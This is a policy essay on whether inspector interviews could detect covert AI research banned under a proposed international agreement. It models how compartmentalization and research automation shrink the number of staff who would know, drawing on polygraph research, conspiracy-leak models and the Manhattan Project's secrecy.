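# Compartmentalization and research automation as limits on what AI lab staff know

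## What interviews are meant to do in an agreement limiting AI research

Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements under which countries would stop certain kinds of AI research. Each country that signed would want to know whether the others were complying, and one of the simplest ways to find out is to ask the people who do the research. The proposals therefore include interviews, in which inspectors from the body that checks compliance would question staff at AI labs, the organisations that develop the most capable AI systems.

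Such an interview can mislead the inspector even when everyone tells the truth. Suppose an agreement bans testing new ways to train more capable models, and an inspector asks a researcher whether anyone at her lab is doing this. The researcher works on making an existing model cheaper to run and knows of no such tests, so she says no. But a few of her colleagues are running them, in a code repository she cannot open and under a project name she has never heard. Even a highly skilled inspector could not learn about the tests by questioning her.

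### What an agreement would ban

The fullest draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers can build it safely. They want a global agreement because they think a narrower one would gain little time. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

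The draft would limit compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train, test and run AI models. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring. Owners could not keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored facilities. But better algorithms let a developer get a more capable model from the same amount of compute, so a cap on training would not stop progress for long. The draft therefore also bans some research. Restricted research here means AI research that an international agreement would ban. Scher and colleagues include work that advances toward superintelligence and work that would make the agreement harder to verify.

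Research is harder to monitor than large training runs. A frontier training run takes thousands of chips, while many of the ideas behind it are first developed on very few. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers produced around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than eight H100s' worth of compute. A cluster of that size would fall under the draft's 16-chip limit, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and a covert team that wanted to test its ideas at scale would need more chips, which would make it easier to spot. Before then, there may be little physical evidence, and the best evidence may be what people know.

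The researchers who matter to frontier AI are few enough to list. Scher estimates that they number between thousands, if one counts only technical staff at the leading companies, and tens of millions, if one counts every software engineer. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall figure.

### Why people are discussing one now

No agreement of this kind exists as of December 2026, but the idea of preparing for one gained ground that July, when employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated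 AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and numbered 1,324 by the time the software developer Simon Willison wrote about the letter.

The signatories asked for much less than MIRI wants. They did not call on any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The experts Nolan consulted attributed the appeal to government to competition. They said a lab that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs want a neutral arrangement that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Verification is therefore close to the centre of the request, though the signatories did not name a method for it.

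The letter is also weak evidence about how interviews might go, since its signatories are the kind of people inspectors would want to question. According to the commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and in one early tally the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of the staff at Google and its AI lab, DeepMind. Some people inside the labs evidently want outside checks. But signing a public letter that one's employer supports is much easier than reporting one's employer to an inspector, and the tally doesn't show how much signatories know about work outside their own teams.

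In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Inspectors would face much the same problem under a speed limit as under a ban, because they would still have to find out what research a lab is doing. Amodei also wants evaluators embedded in the labs with "employee-like access", but an evaluator whose access matched an ordinary employee's would miss whatever that employee can't see.

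Governments have moved more slowly than the letter-writers. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They did reach one understanding, which the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described as an agreement that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement concerns the use of AI in war and does not limit research. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025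 that the political will for their draft did not yet exist, and that still seems right.

### Where interviews appear in the proposals

*Article IX* of the MIRI draft covers the verification of research bans. A division within the agreement's governing structure would develop the methods, and interviews are the first example listed. Staff of the draft's verification body, the ISIA, would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics and researchers who now work in adjacent areas. They could also track where these people live and work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Signatory countries would have to assist. The article does not specify what inspectors would ask, how many people they would interview, or who would choose the interviewees.

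Scher's 2026 paper catalogues 28 mechanisms for verifying research restrictions, grouped by target and sorted within each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. Interviews rank fourth of eight among the methods for finding covert projects, behind whistleblowers and two kinds of intelligence gathering. Inspectors would try to learn whether a researcher had carried out restricted research since the ban took effect, and the researcher's home country might oversee the conversation to guard against misconduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since it gives inspectors an explicit right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher counts interviews among the mechanisms that would be "straightforward to implement", while much of the monitoring of chips still needs research and development, but picks whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and automated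 review of code and AI use as the most useful mechanisms.

Scher's interviewer asks people about their own conduct, which they can usually describe, while the inspector in the scene above asked about the whole lab. Inspectors would ask both kinds of question in practice. A truthful "no" about a researcher's own work clears only that person, so inspectors would still have to interview someone who took part in a violation to discover it. A question about the whole lab could in principle expose the violation in any interview, but only if the interviewee has heard of it.

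Earlier surveys of verification methods also include interviews, among them *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates their feasibility as high, but that rating concerns how easily inspectors could conduct interviews, which may still yield little. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) claims that interviewees may reveal violations unintentionally. This is probably the best argument for interviewing people who have every reason to stay quiet. Someone hiding a project has to keep a false account consistent under questioning, and may contradict a colleague or mention a detail that does not fit. The argument applies only to interviewees who have something to hide.

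### Lying, fear and ignorance

An interview can miss a violation because the person lies, is afraid to speak, or does not know about it. The proposals include remedies for lying and fear.

A researcher who takes part in banned work has strong reasons to lie, since the agreement might make that work a crime. Scher suggests funding better lie detection but acknowledges that scientists have not established the polygraph as a reliable screening tool. Scher thinks even a weak signal could help inspectors decide where to look next. Inspectors can also compare several people's accounts, which makes a lie harder to maintain.

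Fear works differently, because a frightened researcher may want the inspector to find out but worry about losing their job, going to prison or putting their family in danger. Scher's catalogue includes anonymous reporting channels, money, and asylum that extends to a whistleblower's relatives. The suggested oversight of interviews by a researcher's home country could make the researcher more afraid to talk. If that country's government is running the covert project, the researcher has most reason to fear its representative in the room.

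None of this helps with the researcher in the opening scene. A perfect lie detector would confirm that she is sincere, and she would have nothing to report in exchange for a reward. She is honestly ignorant, meaning that she truthfully reports knowing of no restricted work although such work exists. Scher's paper does not discuss interviewees in this position. An inspector would hear the same sincere answer from an honestly ignorant employee of a lab that is breaking the agreement and from a well-informed employee of a lab that is keeping it. How much the inspector can learn from that answer depends on how many people at the lab would know about restricted work if it existed.

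Two different practices can leave staff in this state. The older is the need-to-know rule, under which people receive only the information their own task requires. An engineer who keeps a cluster of chips running, for example, may learn how much power and storage a project needs without learning what its experiments are for. Organisations that apply the rule strictly usually set up compartments, which are bodies of information (documents, code, meetings) open only to people on an approved list. A trusted employee of ten years may be outside a compartment that a new hire joined last week. Dividing an organisation's knowledge this way is called compartmentalization. It is not in itself a sign of guilt, since companies have good reason to keep valuable trade secrets from rivals and spies.

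Research automation, the newer practice, means delegating AI research tasks, from writing code to choosing experiments, to AI systems. AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, do much of this work. An agent asked to make a model learn faster from the same data might write the code, start the experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. The person who set the goal might read every step, a one-page summary, or only the final number.

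A compartment hides a project from most of the staff, but the people inside it still know enough to reveal the work if an inspector finds one of them and that person answers candidly. Automation can shrink this group, because a project needs fewer people and those who remain may understand less of it. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Once the systems are good enough at it, Scher argues, a covert project would need compute but no human experts.

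## How much a truthful "I don't know" proves

An inspector can use Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much a sincere denial should lower their suspicion. They start by expressing their estimate that the lab is breaking the agreement as odds, so 10% becomes 1 to 9. They then multiply those odds by the ratio of the probability of hearing this answer if the lab is breaking the agreement to the probability of hearing it if the lab is complying. An answer's verification value is how much it should change the inspector's estimate, so a ratio close to 1 means it has almost none.

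### One denial

Suppose the inspector asks an employee whether anyone at the lab is doing restricted research, and the employee says no. If the lab is complying, "no" is the answer to expect, leaving aside people who report a violation by mistake. If the lab is violating the agreement, the employee will still say no unless two conditions hold. They must be an informed person, someone who knows enough about the restricted work to reveal it if they answer candidly, and they must actually reveal it, on purpose or by a slip. Let k be the chance that the employee would be informed. Let q be their candour, the chance that an informed person reveals the work in an interview. The chance of a denial is then 1 − kq, and

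odds after the denial = odds before × (1 − kq)

If the employee would certainly know and certainly tell, a denial lowers the estimate from 10% to zero. If they had a 10% chance of knowing and a 30% chance of telling what they knew, it lowers the estimate to 9.7%. If they could not have known, the estimate stays at 10% however honest they are.

Here k is the chance that the employee would know if there were a violation. The inspector cannot learn k from the denial and has to estimate it from how the lab works, for instance from who can open which code and who attends which meetings.

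### A round of random interviews

Now take a lab with N staff, K of whom would be informed if it were breaking the agreement, and an inspector who interviews n people chosen at random. Each informed person has a chance n/N of an interview and a chance q of revealing the work once there, so each exposes the violation with probability qn/N. The violation stays hidden only if all K of them fail to expose it. If their chances are independent, this gives

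chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − qn/N)^K

The inspector should expect qnK/N revelations on average. When this number is well below 1, it roughly equals the chance of detection.

The following numbers are illustrative. A lab has 400 staff, the inspector interviews 20 of them, and candour is 0.3. The inspector starts with a 10% suspicion, and a round is "clean" if nobody reports anything.

| Staff who would know (K) | Expected revelations | Chance of detection | Suspicion after a clean round |
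|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 40 | 0.6 | 45% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 6% | 9.5% |

The inspector hears the same twenty denials in each row. They are nearly conclusive if half the lab would have known, but provide almost no evidence if only four people would have.

A real inspector would not know K. Suppose they think the three values in the table are equally likely, given a violation. Their chance of detecting it is then 49%, the average of the three detection rates. Putting the average K, about 81, into the formula gives 71%, which is too high because large groups are already so easy to catch that their extra members add little to the chance of detection. After a clean round, the inspector should worry more about small groups, because the chance that only four people know about a violation, if there is one, has risen from a third to about 61%.

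### When the formula fails

The formula applies only if the inspector picks names at random. A lab that chose the interviewees could offer twenty people who know nothing, and the chance of detection would be zero.

The assumption that informed people decide independently whether to talk is more doubtful. Suppose the whole project team has had the same briefing from the lab's lawyers, or faces the same threat, so that there is a 30% chance that all of them would talk and a 70% chance that none would. Average candour is still 0.3, but detection cannot exceed 30%, however many people are interviewed. With 200 informed people, detection falls from 95% to 30%, and a clean round leaves the suspicion at 7.2%. The result for four informed people hardly changes, because a sample of twenty seldom includes more than one of them. Real labs probably fall between full independence and this all-or-nothing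 case, so the 95% in the table is best read as an upper limit.

Repeated interviews have the same problem, because someone who lies in the first interview will probably lie in later ones. If each interview had an independent 30% chance of exposing the violation, questioning the same four people five times would expose it 99.9% of the time, but the real chance is lower.

The formula also leaves out false alarms, which sincere people can raise when they misunderstand what they have seen. If 2% of interviewees wrongly reported a violation, twenty interviews at a compliant lab would yield at least one such report about a third of the time. At that rate, if only four people would know of a real violation and the inspector could not tell a true report from a mistaken one, a report would raise the inspector's suspicion from 10% to just 11%.

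### Better lie detection or better choice of interviewee

Perfect lie detection would raise q from 0.3 to 1. In the lab where four people know, that would raise the chance of detection from 6% to about 19%, and a clean round would still leave the suspicion at 8.3%. Detection stays unlikely because, four times out of five, the sample includes none of the four informed people.

If the inspector instead interviews those four people, with candour still at 0.3, the chance of detection is about 76%, and four denials reduce the suspicion to 2.6%. An inspector picking staff at random would have to interview all 400 to do as well, and would need about 212 interviews for a 50% chance of detection.

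Each informed person's chance of exposing the violation is their chance of being interviewed times their candour, so the smaller of the two can increase by a larger factor. Good selection could multiply the 5% chance of an interview by twenty, while candour can rise only by a factor of a little over three. An inspector who already questions most of the staff would gain more from raising candour. Finding the four informed people is the hard part, and it depends on what ordinary staff can say about who does what.

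### What lie detectors can do

Real lie detection falls far short of q = 1. The fullest official review is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), published after the US Department of Energy began polygraph screening at its laboratories. The polygraph records responses such as heart rate, which change when people lie but also when they are anxious. All 57 studies the committee used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. The committee concluded that such tests separate lying from truth-telling "well above chance, though well below perfection". It thought accuracy was almost certainly lower in screening, where the examiner is not asking about a particular incident.

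The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, taking a test more accurate than the committee thought the evidence supported. A strict setting that caught 80% of the spies would fail eight of them, along with 1,598 loyal employees. A lenient setting would fail only 39 loyal employees, but eight of the ten spies would pass. Passing on the strict setting lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200, while passing on the lenient one lowers it only to about 1 in 1,245. The committee judged the test's accuracy "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening".

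Researchers still disagree about the polygraph, though mostly about its use for specific incidents. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, 2019) reviewed the later literature and found that research quality had changed little and that the council's conclusions still stood. In the comparison question technique, the most common forensic polygraph test, the examiner compares a person's reactions to an accusation with their reactions to questions that almost anyone would answer untruthfully.

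Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) were more favourable in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, which pooled 138 datasets and found a correlation of 0.69 between test results and the truth, where 1 would be perfect. Handler works for Converus, a lie-detection company. Much of the dispute is about whether laboratory results apply to real cases. The council thought that they overstate accuracy, while Honts and colleagues found that the test did better when the people taking it had more at stake. Even if Honts and colleagues are right, their result does not justify screening, because, as they note, spies are likely to be very rare among the employees whom agencies screen.

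Screening also poses a problem for inspectors because both vague and precise questions can miss violations. In CREST's *The Polygraph*, a podcast debate from a British security research centre, the psychologist Aldert Vrij pointed out that someone can pass a vague question, such as "Have you done restricted research?", because no particular wrongdoing comes to mind. A precise question, such as "Have you tested a new optimiser since March?", avoids this but lets the person honestly deny one activity while hiding another.

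The psychiatrist Don Grubin, Vrij's opponent in the debate, defended the polygraph mainly as a way of getting people to talk. He cited a British comparison in which sex offenders under supervision made about five times as many relevant disclosures when they faced the test. Vrij replied that whichever examination comes last will tend to produce new disclosures. The council had found no evidence that people confess more readily to a polygraph than to an inert machine they believe is a polygraph. A machine that only frightens people could still raise q.

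The concealed information test, which Vrij considers the best polygraph test available, looks for knowledge instead of lies. The examiner offers several possible answers, only one of them true, and watches whether the examinee reacts to the true one. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, such a test correctly classified 30 of 34 people, after the examiner had set aside five whose charts showed signs of countermeasures. If it did as well in the 400-person lab, it would pick out three or four of the four informed people along with about 47 others, which would be a useful shortlist. But the inspector would already have to know a true detail about the project, such as its code name, to put among the false ones.

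### How many people would know

The calculations depend heavily on K, and nobody has published a figure for how many people at an AI lab would know about a restricted project. The nearest public evidence is the contributor lists in developers' technical papers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, all models from 2023 and 2024. Counting only "core" contributors gives 85, 222 and 712.

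If 287 people in the illustrative lab would know about a violation, twenty random interviews would expose it about 99% of the time. If only 85 would know, the figure is 72%. The result therefore depends a good deal on who counts as knowing, and Baker and colleagues warn that the developers did not define their categories consistently.

Someone could be on the contributor list for writing a test of the finished model, or preparing it for release, without knowing how the developer had trained it. Someone who worked on the training run itself might still not know whether its size or method broke a rule. According to Baker and colleagues, the lists also probably omit data-centre workers and suppliers' staff, some of whom could report certain violations. GPT-4's list, for example, excludes Microsoft, whose cloud division supported the training.

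The bigger difficulty is that the lists cover large, openly announced products from companies that had no reason to limit who took part. A restricted project might be a series of small experiments that never leads to a release, and its managers would have good reason to keep the team small. Baker and colleagues recognise that a violator might involve only a few well-vetted people, and that automation could reduce the number further. So the counts may be a fair guide to K for a lab that breaks the rules carelessly, but not for one that plans the violation.

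Baker and colleagues list interviews as one of six layers of verification, and they think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully implemented. They say the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, while that of interviews depends on accomplices' ability to lie undetected. That seems incomplete, since the formula shows that the number of accomplices matters for interviews too.

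### How long groups keep secrets

A leak could also expose restricted work without an inspector. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models how quickly secrets leak, to show that hoaxes on the scale of a faked moon landing would have collapsed. In the model, each person who knows the secret has a small chance p of exposing it in any year, by accident or on purpose. With K such people, the chance that at least one does so in a year is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^K, and the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−φt).

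Grimes estimated p from three scandals, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out:

- The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, with up to 30,000 people and six years to exposure, gives about 4 in a million per person per year.
- The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin was known to work, gives nearly the same rate from 6,700 people and 25 years.
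- Misleading forensic work at the FBI, with 500 people and six years, gives a rate about 60 times higher.

At the lowest leak rate, a group can keep its risk of exposure under 5% with about 2,500 members if the secret must last five years, or 125 if it must last a century. These limits assume constant membership. For a single past event whose participants gradually die, Grimes's *Correction* (2016) raised the limit from about 650 people to 1,328 for exposure within ten years.

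Under the model, a leak is unlikely to expose a small group. Four people would have less than a 0.02% chance of exposure in ten years at the lowest rate, and only about 1% at the FBI rate. Forty people would have about a 9% chance at the FBI rate. On the illustrative numbers above, a single round of twenty interviews is more likely to expose the group than ten years of waiting for a leak, with a 6% chance for the group of four and 45% for the group of forty. This favours interviews, although the comparison relies on an invented q and a shaky estimate of p.

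In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues that Grimes's estimate of p would be too high because all three cases are secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that did not. Hagen also objects that Grimes used the headcount of whole institutions instead of the number of people in a position to know, which would make p too low. If only 300 of the 30,000 agency staff had known about PRISM, the estimated leak rate per person would be a hundred times higher. Grimes had already acknowledged both problems and had deliberately chosen high headcounts to get a cautious lower bound on p. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), reused the rate from the same cases, so it does not answer Hagen's objections.

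The headcounts are a bigger problem when Grimes applies the model to new cases. Grimes assigned the moon-landing hoax 411,000 conspirators, NASA's peak workforce, but Hagen thinks a few hundred might have been enough. For scientific hoaxes, Grimes argues that other scientists would examine the data and find the fraud unless they were in on it. That is a good defence for published science but a poor one for experiments that a lab never publishes. An inspector who assumed that everyone at a lab would notice restricted work would make the mistake Hagen describes and put far too much trust in interviews that found nothing.

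Hagen adds that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. A lab trying out a new training method might need to hide it only for months, so the hundred-year limits are irrelevant.

None of the people who exposed the three scandals had taken part in the wrongdoing. Edward Snowden was a contractor who discovered the surveillance programme, Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through a job at the Public Health Service, and Frederic Whitehurst reported misconduct by others in the FBI laboratory. Such bystanders count towards K, and they are probably more candid in interviews than participants, since they have less to lose by talking. Strict need-to-know rules reduce K mainly by keeping bystanders from finding out, so the people who do know are mostly those with the strongest reasons to lie.

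## What compartmented staff knew in past weapons programmes

The number of people who would know about a violation depends on how an organisation divides its work. Few organisations have divided it as strictly as the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. The project was a legal wartime effort and nobody sent inspectors to it, but its staff later talked freely about what they had known, and their accounts show roughly what they would have told an inspector. Outside investigators did question staff of two later weapons programmes, one Soviet and one Iraqi.

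### Groves's rule

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, wrote in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that each member "thoroughly understood his part in our total effort — that, and nothing more" (quoted on the blog Isegoria, 2025). Groves thought this rule made people more productive as well as more discreet, because it kept their minds on their own jobs.

According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, the committee in charge of early uranium research adopted strict compartmentalization in 1940, two years before the army took over. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, applied it to a far larger workforce. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without his permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. In Manhattan Project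 Voices' *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, he called written instructions a security hazard, and he avoided giving them. An inspector searching the project's files would therefore have found gaps and relied more on what people remembered.

Groves worried about jobs that cut across compartments as well as about curious individuals. He refused to let uranium plant operators unionise because a union representative would necessarily gain what he called "over-all, detailed knowledge" of the work (quoted in Isegoria's extracts on Oak Ridge). A representative who handled grievances from every building would have learned how the buildings fitted together. An inspector would want to find anyone in a job like that.

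### Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report cited by the historian Wellerstein (2013) in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* Turnover was high, and construction crews at Hanford, the site in Washington State that made plutonium, lost about a fifth of their workers every month. Wellerstein therefore estimates that about half a million people worked on the project during the war. Most employees were building or running the plants at Hanford and at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated uranium. Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand people at most.

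The best-known group at Oak Ridge is the calutron operators. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form the first bomb needed. A calutron separates it by bending a beam of charged uranium atoms in a magnetic field, where heavier atoms follow a wider curve and land in a different place. Tennessee Eastman, the company that ran the plant, hired around 10,000 local women between 1943 and 1945, many of them straight from high school, and trained them for three weeks. They sat on stools for eight-hour shifts, watching meters and turning knobs to keep the needles in range. Nobody explained the letters on the knobs, and supervisors replaced operators who asked too many questions. The operators knew that the right voltages sent more "Product" to a certain box.

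Some of them guessed part of the truth without being told. Wynona Arrington Butner, who had some training in chemistry, said that she and others with a similar background thought the Product was an element near the bottom of the periodic table, where uranium is. Willie Baker heard someone let slip that they were building a bomb, but she could make nothing of it because she had no idea what an atomic bomb was.

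The managers above them knew more. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, said in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*, that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium, but not how the bomb worked or how powerful it would be. He said those below them did not know what they were making.

The scale of Hanford was impossible to hide, even from people with no connection to the project. A congressman mentioned its importance during a debate on spending, and a newspaper reprinted the remark. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war contracts, asked about the huge land purchases at Hanford, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman wrote to a friend that summer that the plant was for a secret weapon with a terrific explosion. He had learned more than most of the construction workers, but he still received no briefing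 as Vice President. Groves was therefore not quite right when he said in a 1965 interview, published by the Nuclear Museum, that as far as he knew Truman had no knowledge of the project until he became President in April 1945.

Los Alamos was more open. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave staff access to any written material that would help them work more effectively, and did not regulate conversation. Staff met every week for a technical colloquium. Groves complained that its speakers said too much about the overall project, and Oppenheimer answered that the colloquium raised morale. They agreed that scientists could attend but technicians could not. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* reproduces a memo on the laboratory's policies in which Oppenheimer sought a middle way between the open exchange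 most scientists wanted and Groves's compartments.

Even at Los Alamos, Groves prohibited discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Oak Ridge and at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the Chicago group that worked on plutonium. This handicapped the people designing the bomb, who needed to know how much material would arrive and when. It also meant that a scientist who understood the bomb completely could not have told an inspector how close the country was to having one.

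### How many people knew the purpose

The usual estimate comes from *Life* magazine, which wrote two weeks after Hiroshima that probably no more than a few dozen men had known the full meaning of the project, and that perhaps only a thousand others had been aware that the work involved atoms. *Time* wrote the same month that workers had heard how urgent the job was but few had known its character. The army also brought in William Laurence of the *New York Times* to write about the bomb. According to The Conversation's *How American journalists covered the first use of the atomic bomb*, he soon knew more than all but a handful of the people working on it.

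*Life*'s lower figure is plausible if "full meaning" covers the design of the bomb, the production plants and the plans for using the bomb, since Groves kept even the staff at Los Alamos from knowing all three. The figure of a thousand looks too low. Scientists at Los Alamos, Chicago, Columbia and Berkeley knew they were working on uranium or plutonium, and so did the senior people Feynman described at Oak Ridge. Operators like Butner had also guessed something close to the truth.

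If there were a thousand such people among the 125,310 employees, an inspector who interviewed twenty employees at random would have had about a 15% chance of reaching at least one of them. With ten thousand, the chance would have been about 81%. In either case, most of those interviewed would have been construction workers or plant operators who did not know what the plants were for.

### Three interviews in 1944

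Suppose that an inspector had reached the project in 1944 and questioned a calutron operator, an engineer at the same plant and the leader of a division at Los Alamos. If all three had answered candidly, they could have told the inspector roughly this:

| | Purpose | Material | Scale | Odd rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calutron operator | War work of some kind | "Product", perhaps a guess at a heavy element | Thousands of operators working in shifts | Searched cars, opened letters, colleagues who vanished after asking questions |
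| Plant engineer | Perhaps a weapon, but not how it worked | Uranium | Rows of huge magnets, enormous use of electricity | A ban on discussing the work with other plants |
| Los Alamos division leader | An atomic bomb, and how to build it | Uranium-235 and plutonium | The laboratory, but not the plants' output | Censored mail, code names for travelling scientists, forbidden topics |

If the inspector had asked only "Are you building an atomic bomb?", the operator would have honestly said no. But she could have answered other questions well. She wore a device that measured her radiation exposure, and staff checked it when she left. She used liquid nitrogen to cool the machine, and she knew it ran on high voltages. An inspector with a physicist on the team could have put these details together and suspected that the plant was separating isotopes, even if the operator did not understand what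 they meant.

The same is true of people outside the plant. Copper was scarce, so the army borrowed silver from the US Treasury to make the coils for the calutron magnets. An officer estimated that they would need between five and ten thousand tons. Anyone who had weighed that silver or wound it into coils could have reported an extraordinarily large electrical installation without knowing what it was for. Suppliers also knew that the builders of the second Oak Ridge plant wanted about a hundred miles of nickel-lined piping, with no more leakage in total than a single pinhole would allow.

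So Groves's rule hid the purpose far better than the materials, the scale or the precautions. He could only disguise those, since people cannot build a plant without seeing it. He kept the name Los Alamos out of the newspapers, but he let the Knoxville papers print social news from Oak Ridge, because complete silence would have drawn attention. Precautions can also give a project away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin about it.

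A need-to-know system also produces a list of the people who know. Los Alamos issued badges coloured by role, and its library recorded who could read which secret documents. An inspector with those lists could have gone straight to the division leader instead of interviewing people at random. A covert project could do without badges, but someone would still have to decide whom to admit.

### What the system cost

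Strict compartments slow some kinds of work, which limits how much a covert project can use them. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, complained about this throughout the war. He argued afterwards that compartments had delayed the work considerably by keeping American scientists from realising that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb.

An episode from 1941 supports Szilard. British scientists had concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible and sent their findings to Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American uranium committee. When the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to ask why nothing was happening, he found that Briggs had locked the report in a safe and that key American physicists had never seen it. But this was one official's caution rather than a system of compartmentalization, and Szilard, who detested Groves, was not a neutral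 judge. Nobody can say how many months sooner the bomb would have been ready with less secrecy.

Groves described a second case. By 1944 the project had several ways of separating uranium, and each team was trying to produce the finished material by its own method. In June, Oppenheimer suggested using one of them, thermal diffusion, to enrich the uranium slightly and then feeding the result into the other plants. This worked well, and Groves admitted that he could not explain why nobody had thought of it at least a year earlier. He suggested that everyone had been thinking in terms of a single process. He may be right, but people who could not discuss one another's plants were also unlikely to notice that the plants could be combined.

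Feynman said in his lecture that the army had assigned young recruits with engineering talent to run the calculating machines at Los Alamos without telling them what the numbers meant, and that the work went slowly. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the project to them, they grew excited, began working nights and invented better procedures. By Feynman's account, the group had solved three problems in the nine months before and solved nine in the three months after, a ninefold increase in speed. Part of the increase came from a new technique of running several problems through the machines at once on cards of different colours, but the recruits would hardly have devised such improvements without knowing what the numbers meant.

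Groves got a smaller effect without telling workers what they were working on. He spoke for a few minutes to about 2,000 construction workers at Oak Ridge and told them that their work was extremely important to the war. The site manager estimated that efficiency rose by 15 to 20%. Groves doubted this, but the progress reports showed a gain of well over 10%.

Ignorance does not seem to have reduced the calutron operators' output. When a manager noticed that they were outproducing the scientists who had developed the machines, he arranged a week-long race, and the operators won. The scientists kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials.

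Compartmentalization could also be dangerous. Feynman recounted how his colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers wheeling around containers of uranium solution. The army had calculated that the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb. Nobody there knew that a far smaller amount can start a chain reaction in water, which slows neutrons and makes them much more effective. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to tell the plant that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for its safety unless the people there understood how the material behaved.

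These accounts suggest that a project can easily keep its routine operators ignorant, but greatly hinders its work if it does the same to people who have to solve problems. Research is mostly problem-solving, which is a reason to expect more informed people in a research project than in a production plant of the same size, at least while people are doing the research.

### Spies and machinists

Some of those who knew about the bomb passed information to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets detailed information on its design. Groves called his spying the "most disastrous break in security", in a passage extracted on Isegoria. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at the laboratory, also gave them detailed design information, and the Department of Energy notes that neither man knew about the other. The laboratory's open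 style had helped to spread the knowledge both men had, which is the usual argument for compartments.

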